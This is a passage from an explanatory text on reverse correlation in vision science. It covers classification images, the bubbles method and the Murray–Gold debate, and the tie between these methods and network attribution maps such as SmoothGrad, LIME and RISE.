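$$\frac{1\times 0.5+0\times 0.5}{1\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71$$

The network that works like nobody beats the one that is identical to half the people.

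| Network | Match with group map | Match with left-eye people | Match with right-eye people | Average over individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both eyes equally | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Uses only the left eye | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Scoring each network against every individual and averaging the scores doesn't fix this, because the two-eye network still scores best (last column). Two people picked at random from a large group match either perfectly or not at all, with an average of 0.5. The left-eye network has the same average and the same mixture of ones and zeros, so it fits into the group like another person. The two-eye network is closer to the average person than any real person is, which should count against it if the aim is to find a network that works like a person.

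Covering the left eye in a further experiment could also separate them. Half the people and the left-eye network would have to guess. The other half of the people would do as well as before, and the two-eye network would do somewhat worse.

Real differences between people are less stark, but they exist. Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2022), in *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, used two-tone pictures that people recognise as faces although no single feature is clear. On each of two days, observers completed 250 trials per picture, each time choosing the more face-like of two noisy versions. In the laboratory experiment, with 19 observers, each person's maps of upright faces correlated 0.24 on average with their own maps from the other day and 0.22 with other people's maps (both after Fisher's transformation, which hardly changes values this small). The difference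 is tiny but statistically significant.

These numbers understate the differences between people, because every map included the picture itself, which makes any two maps look alike. Canas-Bajo and Whitney allowed for this by comparing all correlations with those from shuffled answers. They also looked only at the solid black areas, where the picture has no detail that could make the maps similar. Across both experiments, the correlations in those areas were 0.04 within a person and 0.02 between people. These figures suggest that only about half of what is consistent in one person's map appears in another's, but they are so small and so heavily rounded that this estimate is very rough.

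Publishing individual results is a simple precaution against misleading averages. In *Facial feature representations in visual working memory*, the eyes received about 28% of the total weight when people had to remember a face for one second. That average could come from everyone giving the eyes about 28%, or from a few people who rely on them almost entirely. The study also reports each participant's weights, so readers can check which is true.

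### Seeing letters in pure noise

A classification image can also show a pattern that was never in the stimulus, which is sometimes what the experimenter wants. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) asked people to detect a letter S in white noise that contained no letters. The observers "firmly believed" that they saw it. Averaging the noise from the trials on which they reported an S produced a map with an S in it, which must have come from their own idea of the letter. In another experiment, observers saw a smile on a face where the mouth was only noise.

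The experiment took 20,000 trials, even though the images were only 50 by 50 pixels and a letter is much simpler than a face. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate how many trials a map needs, this gives an expected correlation of about 0.85 with the template. With a tenth of the trials, the expected correlation would be about 0.45, and researchers looking at the map would, much like the observers, be searching noise for a shape they already had in mind.

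### Drawing faces from people's choices

Social psychologists use reverse correlation to picture what people think a member of some group looks like. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017), in *Visualising mental representations*, describe the usual procedure. The experimenter starts with a base image, typically a blurred average of many faces, and makes two versions, one with a noise pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. The participant picks the version that looks, for example, more trustworthy or more female, and does this 300 to 1,000 times. The average of the chosen noise patterns, laid over the base image, is the classification image.

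Dotsch and colleagues (2008) asked Dutch participants to choose the more Moroccan-looking face. Other people then rated the resulting images, and they rated those from more prejudiced participants as more criminal-looking. Nobody had mentioned criminality while the participants were choosing, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

This procedure always produces a face, even when a participant presses buttons at random, because the base image is a face. Averaged noise is very faint, so researchers usually stretch its contrast to match the base image. If they stretch each participant's map separately, a random participant's noise becomes as vivid as a careful participant's signal. Human raters can't be relied on to notice, since they may also read character into an expression that arose by chance.

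The noise is smoother than white noise, and 4,092 numbers are enough to describe each pattern, compared with 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. This helps a great deal, but in the idealised calculation, 1,000 trials still give an expected correlation of only 0.27 between a participant's estimated and true weights.

Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, proposed a statistic to tell whether an individual map contains any signal. It is called infoVal and uses the length of the map, before any stretching:

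$$x=\sqrt{\sum_i \bar{p}_i^{\,2}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of the chosen noise at pixel $i$. Random choices mostly cancel, leaving a short map. Consistent choices have something in common that survives the averaging and makes the map longer. To find out how long a random map would be, the researcher simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same pairs of images. The score is then

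$$\text{infoVal}=\frac{x_{\text{obs}}-\text{median}(x_{\text{sim}})}{1.4826\times \text{MAD}(x_{\text{sim}})}$$

MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median, and the constant 1.4826 scales it to estimate the standard deviation. The result works like a z-score, and values above 1.96 count as evidence of signal.

Brinkman and colleagues tested the score on 151 people, who each chose the more male or more female face in 1,000 pairs. Maps with higher scores were easier to recognise as male or female, and participants with higher scores produced more similar maps when they repeated the task a few days later. Scores exceeded 1.96 for 68% of the people tested in a laboratory and 54% of those tested online. The remaining maps could not be distinguished from maps produced by random button-pressing, even after 1,000 trials of a task as easy as telling men from women.

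The true share is probably larger. In *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019) found that the original code omitted the constant 1.4826 and measured length by adding absolute values instead of squares. The missing constant mattered much more, inflating the scores by nearly half. With the correct formula, the false-positive rate in simulations falls from 4.1% to 0.6%, but the test misses more real signal. For simulated participants who answer randomly on three-quarters of 1,000 trials, it detects the signal in 30% of cases, down from 55%.

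A high infoVal is weak evidence of what the signal is. The simulated participants in these tests picked the brighter image of each pair and scored very well. A real participant who did the same when asked for the more trustworthy face would also pass. A map can also pass without being accurate. In the idealised example with 4,092 weights, the map that correlates only 0.27 with the template is about 4% longer than a random one. That is more than three standard deviations above chance, so the map would easily pass the threshold even though it is mostly noise.

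Group maps look far better, but they bring back the problem of pooling and add a statistical one. If two groups of participants all choose at random, their group maps will still differ by chance, and one face might seem to smile a little more. If a hundred judges then rate the two maps, most will notice the smile, and a test that treats the judges as the sample will find a highly significant difference. But because the judges all rated the same two maps, their agreement doesn't show whether another set of participants would produce the same difference.

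Cone and colleagues (2020) examined this design in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. According to *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024), Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have an inflated false-positive rate, which does not mean that two-thirds of the findings are false. They recommend having judges rate each participant's map, so that the analysis includes differences between participants. Because individual maps are so poor, Schmitz and colleagues try to improve them by showing 12 or 20 noisy faces on each trial instead of two, which makes a participant more likely to find one that resembles what they have in mind. In two experiments, judges rated the resulting images as good as or better than those from the standard method.

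Experimenters can also check a classification image when they know what it should show. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, had participants memorise a particular face and then choose, from pairs of noisy faces, the one more like it. A deep-learning face-recognition model then measured how similar each classification image was to the memorised face, so the result did not depend on human raters. The similarity became stable after a little over 200 trials, and the images contained features of the memorised face, though results varied a lot across participants and faces.

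A stable similarity score is weak evidence here, because the score will settle once further trials hardly change the average, whatever the average contains. A stricter test is whether the model can identify which face a group had memorised. The group map from people who had memorised one face was more similar to that face than the map from people who had memorised another, but the model could not always identify the memorised face. The problem could be in the memories, the maps or the model, which may struggle because such models normally compare photographs, and a blurred face covered in averaged noise is very different from those.

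## The bubbles method: which regions help an observer answer correctly

A classification image shows every region that influences an observer's answers, including regions that carry no information, such as the gaps in a Kanizsa square. Someone studying how people recognise faces may want to know only which parts of a face help them answer correctly. In 2001 Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns of the University of Glasgow introduced a method for finding these parts. They covered the picture with a grey mask and let people see it only through randomly placed, soft-edged round holes called bubbles.

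### A face through random holes

Each trial of a bubbles experiment has four steps:

1. The computer picks a picture and a random position for each bubble.
2. It builds a mask $W$, which is 1 at the centre of a bubble, falls off around it along a Gaussian curve, and is 0 far from any bubble. It multiplies the picture's contrast by $W$, so everything outside the bubbles turns plain grey.
3. The observer answers, and the computer stores the mask and whether the answer was correct.
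4. An adaptive procedure adds bubbles if the observer is doing badly and removes them if the observer is doing well, which keeps performance near a set level such as 75% correct.

At the end, the experimenter adds up the masks from the correct trials and divides by the sum of the masks from all trials, pixel by pixel:

$$B = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} W}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} W}$$

The result is the bubbles image, $B$. Its value at each pixel is the proportion of correct answers, with each trial weighted by how visible the pixel was. If a pixel beside the left eye was fully visible on 200 trials and hidden on the rest, and the observer got 180 of those 200 right, its value is 0.90. A pixel whose visibility made no difference has a value of about 0.75, the observer's overall score.

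Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied the method to three tasks with the same pictures. Forty-five students memorised ten faces, five male and five female, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Fifteen were then asked to name the face, fifteen to say whether it was male or female, and fifteen to say whether it was expressive. Each student completed 1,000 trials without feedback, and the analysis used the last 500.

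These bubbles also sampled the level of detail. Bonnar and colleagues split each face into six versions, from very blurred to very fine. The most blurred version was always visible as a background. Each of the other five had its own mask, with larger bubbles for the coarser versions, and the student saw the sum of what the bubbles revealed.

At the finest level of detail, the eyes, mouth and chin helped students name the face. Only the eye on the left of the picture helped them tell male from female, and only the mouth helped them judge expression. At coarser levels, the maps for the three tasks looked more alike. Each map averages over fifteen students, so it could combine regions that no single student used together.

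To be correct 75% of the time, students needed an average of 33 bubbles to name a face, 20 to judge its sex and 15 to judge its expression. Guessing gives 10% correct with ten names and 50% with two options, so a student naming faces has to see more to reach 75%. The bubble counts therefore don't measure how much of a face each judgment requires.

Bonnar and colleagues ran the same experiment on a simulated observer that compared the visible fragments with stored pictures and chose the best match. Its maps only partly resembled the human ones, so people weren't simply using the places where the pictures differed most.

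### Fragments and whole faces

People may recognise a face differently when they can see only parts of it. Gosselin and Schyns included a control for this in their 2001 study, which Murray and Gold describe. Observers identified whole faces, faces showing only the regions marked as helpful in the bubbles experiment, and faces showing only the regions marked as unhelpful. Over a range of exposure times, they did about as well with the helpful regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the unhelpful ones. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the helpful regions were the ones people use to recognise whole faces.

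One of Murray and Gold's two reasons for doubt is that Gosselin and Schyns equalised the total contrast energy (the sum of squared contrasts) across the three kinds of picture. If the helpful regions hold a quarter of a face's energy, for example, equalising doubles their contrast when they appear alone. Observers did slightly better with the helpful regions than with the whole face, and Gosselin and Schyns themselves thought the higher contrast was probably why. At equal contrast, observers might have done worse with the helpful regions than with the whole face, perhaps much worse.

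The other doubt, which would remain even if the contrasts matched, is that the bubbles image can highlight features a person doesn't use when looking at a whole face. Suppose any one of four features is enough to tell a face from one other face, and a person looking at whole faces uses only the left eye. The mask often hides the left eye, so the person uses whichever feature is visible and guesses if there is none. All four features then have a value of 1.00 in the bubbles image, against a background of 0.75. The control would support this map, because a picture of the four features includes the left eye and is as easy to identify as the whole face.

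If the person had used only the left eye of the face throughout the bubbles experiment, only that feature would have stood out. The adaptive procedure would also have had to show each feature on half the trials, instead of about 16%, for the person to reach 75% correct. Someone may therefore need few bubbles because they are flexible about which features they use, not because they normally use little of the face.

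There is some evidence that people switch in this way. Murray and Gold cite two studies of letters. In one, the experimenters showed only a narrow range of detail on each trial, and people could identify the letters from whichever range they saw. In the other, people saw intact letters but relied on one narrow range. The same could happen with the parts of a face.

### Helping and influencing

A classification image shows every region where changes influence the observer's answer, while a bubbles image shows only the regions that make a correct answer more or less likely when the observer sees them.

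Gosselin and Schyns distinguish three kinds of information. Represented information consists of the features in the observer's template, which a classification image recovers. Available information consists of the features that objectively distinguish the possible answers, which an ideal observer would use. They propose that potent information, which a bubbles image recovers, is the overlap of the other two. The gaps in the Kanizsa square are represented but not available, so they should not be potent.

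Murray and Gold made this proposal exact for the linear observer. With signals $I_X$ and $I_Y$, template $T$ and a bubble of shape $b$, they showed that the expected bubbles image is approximately

$$E[B] = u + v\,\big(b * b * [\,T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\,]\big)$$

Here $\circ$ means multiplying two images pixel by pixel, $*$ means blurring, and $u$ and $v$ are constants that depend on factors such as the observer's percentage correct and internal noise. The template represents the information the observer uses, and the difference between the signals represents the information available. The bubbles image contains the product of the two, blurred twice by the bubble.

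To see where the two blurs come from, let $Q$ be an image with a 1 at the centre of each bubble and 0 everywhere else, so that $W = b * Q$. When the signal is $X$, the decision value is

$$s = (W \circ I_X)\cdot T + Z = Q \cdot \big(b * [\,T \circ I_X\,]\big) + Z$$

The second form holds for any symmetrical bubble. It contains the first blur because a bubble also reveals the pixels around its centre. The observer therefore acts as if judging a field of dots with the template $b * [T \circ I_X]$, and averaging $Q$ over trials answered "X" recovers that template, up to constants. The second blur arises because the experimenter adds up the masks rather than the bubble positions. Applying the same Gaussian blur twice is equivalent to applying one about 1.4 times as wide.

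The signal difference appears because a bubble that pushes the observer towards "X" helps when the signal is $X$ and hurts when it is $Y$. If a region looks the same in both signals, these effects cancel, provided the observer gives both answers equally often and the observer's decision value is equally variable for both signals.

### What the product leaves out

A row of seven pixels is enough to show what a bubbles image can miss. Let the two signals differ by 1 at the two pixels on each end and be blank in the middle, like one side of a Kanizsa square:

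$$I_X - I_Y = (1,1,0,0,0,1,1)$$

One observer uses the whole side, with the template $(1,1,1,1,1,1,1)$. Another uses only the ends, with the template $(1,1,0,0,0,1,1)$. Their classification images would be proportional to these templates, so the difference would be plain after enough trials. Multiplying either template by the signal difference gives the same result, $(1,1,0,0,0,1,1)$. If each blur spreads a pixel's value with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, both observers have the same bubbles image, apart from the constants:

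$$(0.63,\ 0.63,\ 0.31,\ 0.13,\ 0.31,\ 0.63,\ 0.63)$$

No number of trials would separate them. The blur also spreads some weight from the ends to the blank pixels for both observers, including the one who ignores the middle.

For a linear observer, a classification image contains more information than a bubbles image. The formula lets a researcher calculate the bubbles image for any size of bubble from the classification image, but not the reverse. Bubbles experiments do seem to need fewer trials, but Murray and Gold suspect that this is only because the double blur leaves so little detail to estimate. If so, classification image experiments with coarser noise might need just as few.

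The overlap rule can fail with other observers. In Ahumada's vernier task, a bubble over the line that never moved would help anyone who compares the two lines. The bubbles image would show that line as potent information, even though it was never available information.

Murray and Gold conclude that the method is superfluous for linear observers and hard to interpret for nonlinear ones. This is slightly too harsh, since under any model $B$ is how often people answered correctly when they could see a given place. They accept that the method is adequate for someone who only wants to know which places help, provided the bubbles don't change how people do the task.

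### Fat and thin squares through bubbles

To test whether bubbles do change it, Murray and Gold returned to the task of telling fat Kanizsa squares from thin ones. They used the version with an illusory square and the one in which all the inducers face the same way, so no square appears.

Three students did both versions, viewing the figures through bubbles. Each worked for two or three one-hour sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials and saw each figure for a fifth of a second. The adaptive procedure kept them at about 71% correct, which took 30 bubbles on average.

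In the version with no square, all three students' bubbles images peaked at two or three inducers. With the intact figure, Gold's three observers and five more whom Murray tested had each used only one. If the method made no difference and three of these eleven people happened to use several inducers, the chance that those three would be the ones in the bubbles experiment is 1 in 165. It seems more likely that the students used whichever inducer the bubbles revealed.

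In the version with the illusory square, one student relied on a single inducer, whereas everyone in the classification-image experiments had used at least one whole side. This makes sense, because a few scattered fragments don't produce a strong impression of a square. The gaps were necessarily empty in all the bubbles images, because a bubble over a blank region reveals nothing and so can't affect accuracy.

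A bubbles image can differ from a classification image even if the observer does nothing differently, so Murray and Gold also checked the results against their formula. They used the earlier classification images as templates to calculate the bubbles images those observers should have produced. For the version with no square, the prediction showed only the two edges of the top-left inducer. The measured images were clearly different.

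The bubbles experiment also used white inducers turned by 10 degrees, while the original used black ones turned by 1.75 degrees. But Murray had replicated the original result with white inducers turned by up to 8 degrees, so these differences probably don't explain the change. A stronger design would have run both methods on the same people.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Gosselin and Schyns defended their method in *No troubles with bubbles*. Murray and Gold (2004) answered its arguments one by one in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, and the account of the defence here follows that reply.

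Gosselin and Schyns objected that the linear observer is too simple a model to set standards for research on visual categorisation. They added that the analysis covers only bubbles that reveal patches of the picture, not bubbles applied to a more abstract description of it, such as levels of detail. Murray and Gold replied that the analysis works for any description of the stimulus, as long as the decision value is linear in that description, and that many nonlinear observers behave almost linearly when the stimuli vary only a little. The second point is weaker for bubbles than for faint noise, because bubbles remove most of the picture, and a different part of it each time.

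Gosselin and Schyns accepted the formula but argued that the template can still be recovered. If each bubble is a single pixel, there is no blurring, and dividing the bubbles image by the signal difference gives the template. Murray and Gold replied that the constant $u$ must be subtracted first, which is easy, and that nobody had run an experiment with single-pixel bubbles. Their main objection was that the division is impossible wherever the signals are the same, and observers often use such places, including the fixed line in the vernier task, the gaps in the Kanizsa square, and the moments just before or after a brief target. The division is also unreliable where the signals are nearly the same. Where the difference is a fiftieth of its maximum, for example, the random error after division is fifty times larger than where the difference is greatest.

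In a new experiment, Gosselin and Schyns also had people identify faces both through bubbles and in additive noise, and found that people used roughly similar information in both cases. Murray and Gold dispute the calculation. They argue that with many faces and two possible answers, a linear observer would normally have a template for each face, so the noise should be analyzed separately for each combination of face and answer. But Murray and Gold's own formula covers only two signals, so it doesn't directly describe an experiment with many faces either.

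Murray and Gold also say that success in one task can't show that bubbles are safe in general, because the fat and thin Kanizsa squares are a counterexample. Their logic is sound, and they say the defence never explained what was wrong with their experiment. But a single counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. The Kanizsa task may be an extreme case, because what people see in it depends so much on the whole figure.

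The two sides also disagreed about whether bubbles are more disruptive than additive noise. Murray and Gold argued that people always have to cope with internal noise, so moderate external noise is familiar to them. Gosselin and Schyns answered that people also have to recognise partly hidden objects. Murray and Gold found this comparison "more than a little strained", because one object usually hides a large continuous part of another, and people rarely identify faces through 25 small holes.

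Another argument concerned thresholds, the contrast energy people need to do a task. Thresholds rise linearly with external noise, as expected if people use the same template throughout. Gosselin and Schyns reported a similar pattern for bubbles, where the energy the complete face needed fell linearly as the number of bubbles grew. Murray and Gold find their interpretation plausible but unproven. They also object that this experiment used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, whereas earlier ones used around 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny bubbles, every feature is partly visible on nearly every trial, so people have little reason to switch between features.

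Additive noise can change how observers do a task. Murray and Gold themselves cite a study in which people used different parts of a face depending on which parts the noise covered. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of noise, since most psychophysical research uses Gaussian white noise (Conrey and Gold, 2009).

### Milder noise

The two sides came closest to agreeing on a remedy. Murray and Gold argue that bubbles differs from ordinary reverse correlation in that the experimenter multiplies the picture by the noise instead of adding the noise to it. They suggest giving each pixel a random multiplier with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so that its contrast goes slightly up or down while the whole picture stays visible. For a linear observer, this would recover the same information as bubbles. They regard using many tiny bubbles as much the same idea. In *Classification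 images*, a review of the field, Murray (2011) includes a variant with multiplicative noise among the method's main developments.

The milder noise needs many more trials. If a patch of the picture is fully visible on 30% of trials and hidden on the rest, the standard deviation of its contrast is about 1.5 times the mean. With the milder noise, it is 0.1 times the mean. For a linear observer at the same percentage correct, the number of trials needed for an equally clear map rises with the square of the ratio between these two standard deviations, so the milder noise would need about 230 times as many. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the mean would need about nine times as many and still leave most of the picture visible.

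It takes less work to find the regions with bubbles and then test them on whole faces. Robinson, Blais and colleagues (2014), in *The dual nature of the human face*, did this for judgments of trustworthiness and dominance. For each judgment, 50 people rated 300 computer-generated faces through 50 bubbles, and then rated the same faces in full. Because these judgments have no correct answer, Robinson and colleagues related the change in each rating to the positions of the bubbles. Seeing the eyes and mouth made faces look more trustworthy. Seeing the eyebrows made them look more dominant, and seeing the lower left jaw made them look less dominant.

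The researchers knew of the concern that bubbles stop people from taking in a face as a whole, and they had chosen the number of bubbles by eye. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which they showed 20 new people both photographs of real faces and computer-generated faces, with most of the pixels visible. They used the first experiment's maps to strengthen or weaken the contrast of different regions. These subtle changes altered how trustworthy or dominant the faces looked.

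*What you look at is what you use* compares bubbles with whole faces in another way. Observers learned eight faces, then identified them first in full view, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and then through bubbles. The study concludes that each person's pattern of fixations reflects the information that person uses to identify faces. If bubbles had made everyone use whatever was visible, these differences between people should have faded from the bubbles maps.

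Both studies suggest that bubbles maps of faces capture something about how people see whole faces. Neither rules out a case like the four-feature example, where a person uses only the left eye of a whole face but their map also shows three other features. Robinson and colleagues changed the contrast of all the marked regions together, so one region could have produced the whole effect. Changing the contrast of one marked region at a time on an otherwise intact face would show which of them people still use when nothing is hidden.

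## Attribution maps as reverse correlation run on a network

One attribution method uses additive noise and estimates the same quantity as a classification image, while another uses random masks and computes a bubbles image from a network's scores. Researchers can therefore run the same experiment on a person and a network, and they can also check a network's attribution map without involving people.

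### The gradient and its average

Let $f(x)$ be a network's score for the chosen class on image $x$. The gradient map, $\nabla f(x)$, shows how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter while the others stay the same. For a linear observer, the gradient equals the template on every image. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, and it can change sharply between two images that look identical.

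Suppose the score depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel as $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$. Any sizeable increase in brightness raises the score. But the small sine term makes the gradient $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which ranges from −4 to 6. At some brightness levels, the gradient map would therefore show the pixel as strong evidence against the class.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients:

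$$SG_\sigma(x) = E\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. Where the plain gradient is −4, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an average of 1.00, which matches the overall trend. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the average is still −3.4. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) points out that the gradient map is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero.

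### The same map from outputs alone

SmoothGrad seems to require access to the inside of the network, because that is how a computer calculates gradients. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, shows that the outputs are enough. Write $\varphi(z)$ for the probability density of the noise, which is proportional to $\exp(-|z|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla\varphi(z) = -\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(z)$$

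The average gradient is an integral over all noise fields. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the network to the noise density, and the boundary terms vanish because the density falls off so fast:

$$E[\nabla f(x+z)] = \int \nabla f(x+z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = -\int f(x+z)\,\nabla\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{E[z\,f(x+z)]}{\sigma^2}$$

On the right, each noise field is multiplied by the output it produced. The average of these products, divided by the noise variance, equals the average gradient. xcorr's *Reverse correlation* (2020), a post by a computational neuroscientist, notes that this is the response-triggered average that physiologists compute for neurons. Evolution strategies, which optimise functions whose gradients are unavailable, use the same formula.

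A person's answers fit the formula too. Score each answer as $R = 1$ for $X$ and $R = 0$ for $Y$, and let $p$ be the share of $X$ answers when noise covers one fixed image. The average noise on $X$ trials is $E[zR]/p$. Since the noise averages zero overall, its average on $Y$ trials is $-E[zR]/(1-p)$. The classification image around that one image is the difference between them:

$$E[z \mid X] - E[z \mid Y] = \frac{E[zR]}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}\;\nabla \bar P(x)$$

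$\bar P(x)$ is the probability that the person answers $X$, averaged over the noise around $x$. So the classification image is a smoothed gradient of the person's choices, up to a constant that is the same for every pixel. This is true of any observer, linear or not. A nonlinear observer may have no single template to recover, but its classification image still shows which small changes would, on average, make an $X$ answer more likely. The four-pile formula for two signals adds the smoothed gradients around each.

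A reverse correlation map and a SmoothGrad map match only if they describe the same output. A network's answer is a discrete choice, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad uses a class score instead. To compare a network with a person, a researcher can collect the network's choices in noise and average the noise fields in the same way as for a person. A SmoothGrad map of the class score may look different, because a pixel that raises the score for "husky" could raise the score for "wolf" just as much and leave the choice unchanged.

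### What answers cost compared with gradients

A gradient gives more information than an output because it contains a number for every pixel instead of one for the whole image. For a linear network with 50,176 pixels, a single gradient gives the exact template, but solving for the same weights from outputs takes about 50,000 of them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derived bounds on how many noisy samples guarantee a given accuracy for general functions of $d$ inputs. The number grows with $\log d$ when gradients are available and with $d \log d$ when only outputs are. In their experiments, both approaches needed far fewer samples than the bounds, but gradients still converged faster.

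People give only answers, so their smoothed gradient has to be estimated from many trials. At full resolution, the number of trials needed is the one worked out earlier for classification images. This is feasible for coarse noise, but usually not for every pixel of a photograph.

Removing the constant part of a network's score reduces the number of images needed to estimate its map. Suppose the score stays around 0.9 and the noise moves it by about 0.05. Subtracting 0.9 from every score before averaging leaves the expected map unchanged but makes the random error about 18 times smaller. Without the subtraction, the same reduction would take over 300 times as many images. Pairing each noise field with its negative, as xcorr recommends, also cancels the constant part. The paired faces in social psychologists' experiments work in a similar way.

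### When the maps come apart

The identity holds for signed gradients. Researchers often show only the size of a gradient. If they average first and then drop the sign, they can still compare the map with a classification image by dropping its sign too. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging produces a different quantity. For example, an observer that responds equally to a bright or a dark spot has a blank classification image. If $f = z^2$ at the spot's pixel and the starting image is grey, the gradient is $2z$, which averages to zero, so signed SmoothGrad is blank there too. The average absolute gradient is about $1.6\sigma$, so an unsigned map would show the spot clearly. The unsigned map is more informative in this case, but averaging the noise by answer would not reproduce it, however many trials are averaged.

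Moving the starting point can reveal the spot. If the image already has a faint bright spot, adding light there raises the output, and both signed maps show a positive weight. xcorr describes how Movshon and colleagues used this method in 1978 on neurons that respond to a line whether it is bright or dark. They kept one line in view and measured how a second line changed the response.

The noise also has to be Gaussian unless the output is linear. Suppose an output is $f = z_1 + z_2^3$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are changes to two pixels, each randomly +1 or −1. Weighting the noise by the output gives both pixels a weight of 1, but the average gradients are 1 and 3. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, both calculations give 1 and 3. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* reports the same problem for neurons. Reverse correlation works with any stimuli if a neuron responds linearly,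 but it fails for nonlinear neurons when the stimuli are natural scenes, because these are not Gaussian. Gaussian noise with correlated pixels still works with the covariance correction described earlier.

Clipping can easily make the noise non-Gaussian accidentally. A screen cannot show a pixel brighter than white, so software cuts off values above 1. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens on 31% of trials. To fix this, the experimenter can save the noise from before clipping and treat the clipping as part of the observer. The identity then still holds, as long as the gradients are also computed through the clipping step.

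Finally, the noise level has to be the same for both maps. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, derived an upper bound on how far SmoothGrad can differ from the plain gradient, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. More noise also makes the maps more stable across retraining on different data, so no amount of noise is correct in general. But a human map made with strong noise and a network map made with weak noise average over different sets of images, and they could disagree even if the person and the network were identical.

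### LIME and RISE

LIME, the method that exposed the snow classifier, replaces Gaussian noise with random hiding. It divides the image into $d$ segments of similar pixels and flips a coin for each one. Segments that come up 1 stay, and those that come up 0 receive a filler, such as black, a blur or the segment's average colour. LIME repeats this many times, records the class score $f$ for each altered image, and fits a weight $v_j$ to every segment by minimising

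$$\sum_{\text{samples}} \pi(m)\,\big(f(x_m) - v\cdot m\big)^2 + \lambda |v|^2$$

Here $m$ is the list of coin flips, $x_m$ is the altered image, and $\pi(m)$ gives more influence to images with fewer hidden segments. The last term pulls the weights towards zero. This is regression on random changes, much like the regression used for classification images, but with perhaps 20 weights instead of 50,000.

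Agarwal and colleagues proved that a simplified LIME has the same expected map as SmoothGrad. This version adds Gaussian noise to individual pixels and drops both the weighting $\pi$ and the penalty. Ordinary LIME on photographs does neither, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Ordinary LIME can also be unstable, which Tan and colleagues trace to its default weighting. With 20 segments, an image with one hidden segment has a weight of about $10^{-7}$ compared with the intact image, and an image with half its segments hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Coin flips almost never leave 19 or 20 segments visible, so nearly every sample has a negligible weight and the penalty dominates the fit. In one of their examples, two LIME maps of the same image for the same network had an overlap score below 0.4 out of 1, even with 16,384 samples each. A poor match between a LIME map and a human map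 may therefore come partly from LIME's own randomness, which can be measured by running LIME twice.

RISE is the bubbles method applied to a network's scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply a photograph $I$ by a random mask $M_i$, record the class score, and repeat this $N$ times. The value of the map at pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,E[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\circ M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

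The numerator of the bubbles image is the sum of the masks from correct trials, which equals the sum of all masks weighted by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Replacing those weights with class scores gives the numerator of RISE. The bubbles denominator is the sum of all the masks, and the RISE denominator is the number of masks times the expected mask. The two are close when there are many random masks.

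| | Bubbles image | RISE map |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | several, each with a correct answer | one photograph |
| Mask | soft round holes in random places | coarse random grid, enlarged, smoothed and shifted |
| Amount visible | adjusted to keep accuracy near a set level | fixed in advance |
| Recorded each time | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | score for the chosen class |
| Value at a pixel | proportion correct when the pixel is visible | average score when the pixel is visible |

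Petsiuk and colleagues use RISE to explain some odd mistakes. The network ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

RISE also has the limitation that Murray and Gold found in bubbles. Take a linear network with the template $(2, 1, 1)$ and a photograph whose three pixels differ from the filler by $(1, 2, 0)$. If the mask shows each pixel half the time, the expected RISE map is $(3, 3, 2)$. The first two pixels tie because RISE multiplies the template by the image's differences from the filler. The third gets only the network's average score, since hiding it changes nothing. The gradient map is $(2, 1, 1)$, which differs from the RISE map even though both are correct about the same network. SmoothGrad should therefore be compared with a human classification image, and RISE with a human bubbles image.

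### A network as the observer

Researchers have also run the vision scientists' experiments on networks. Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of new digits correctly. They then showed it a million 28-by-28-pixel images of white noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and vague digits began to appear after about 10,000 images. The network classified most of the noise as an 8, and Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. When they fed the averages back into the network, it classified every one correctly except the 8, which it labelled a 2.

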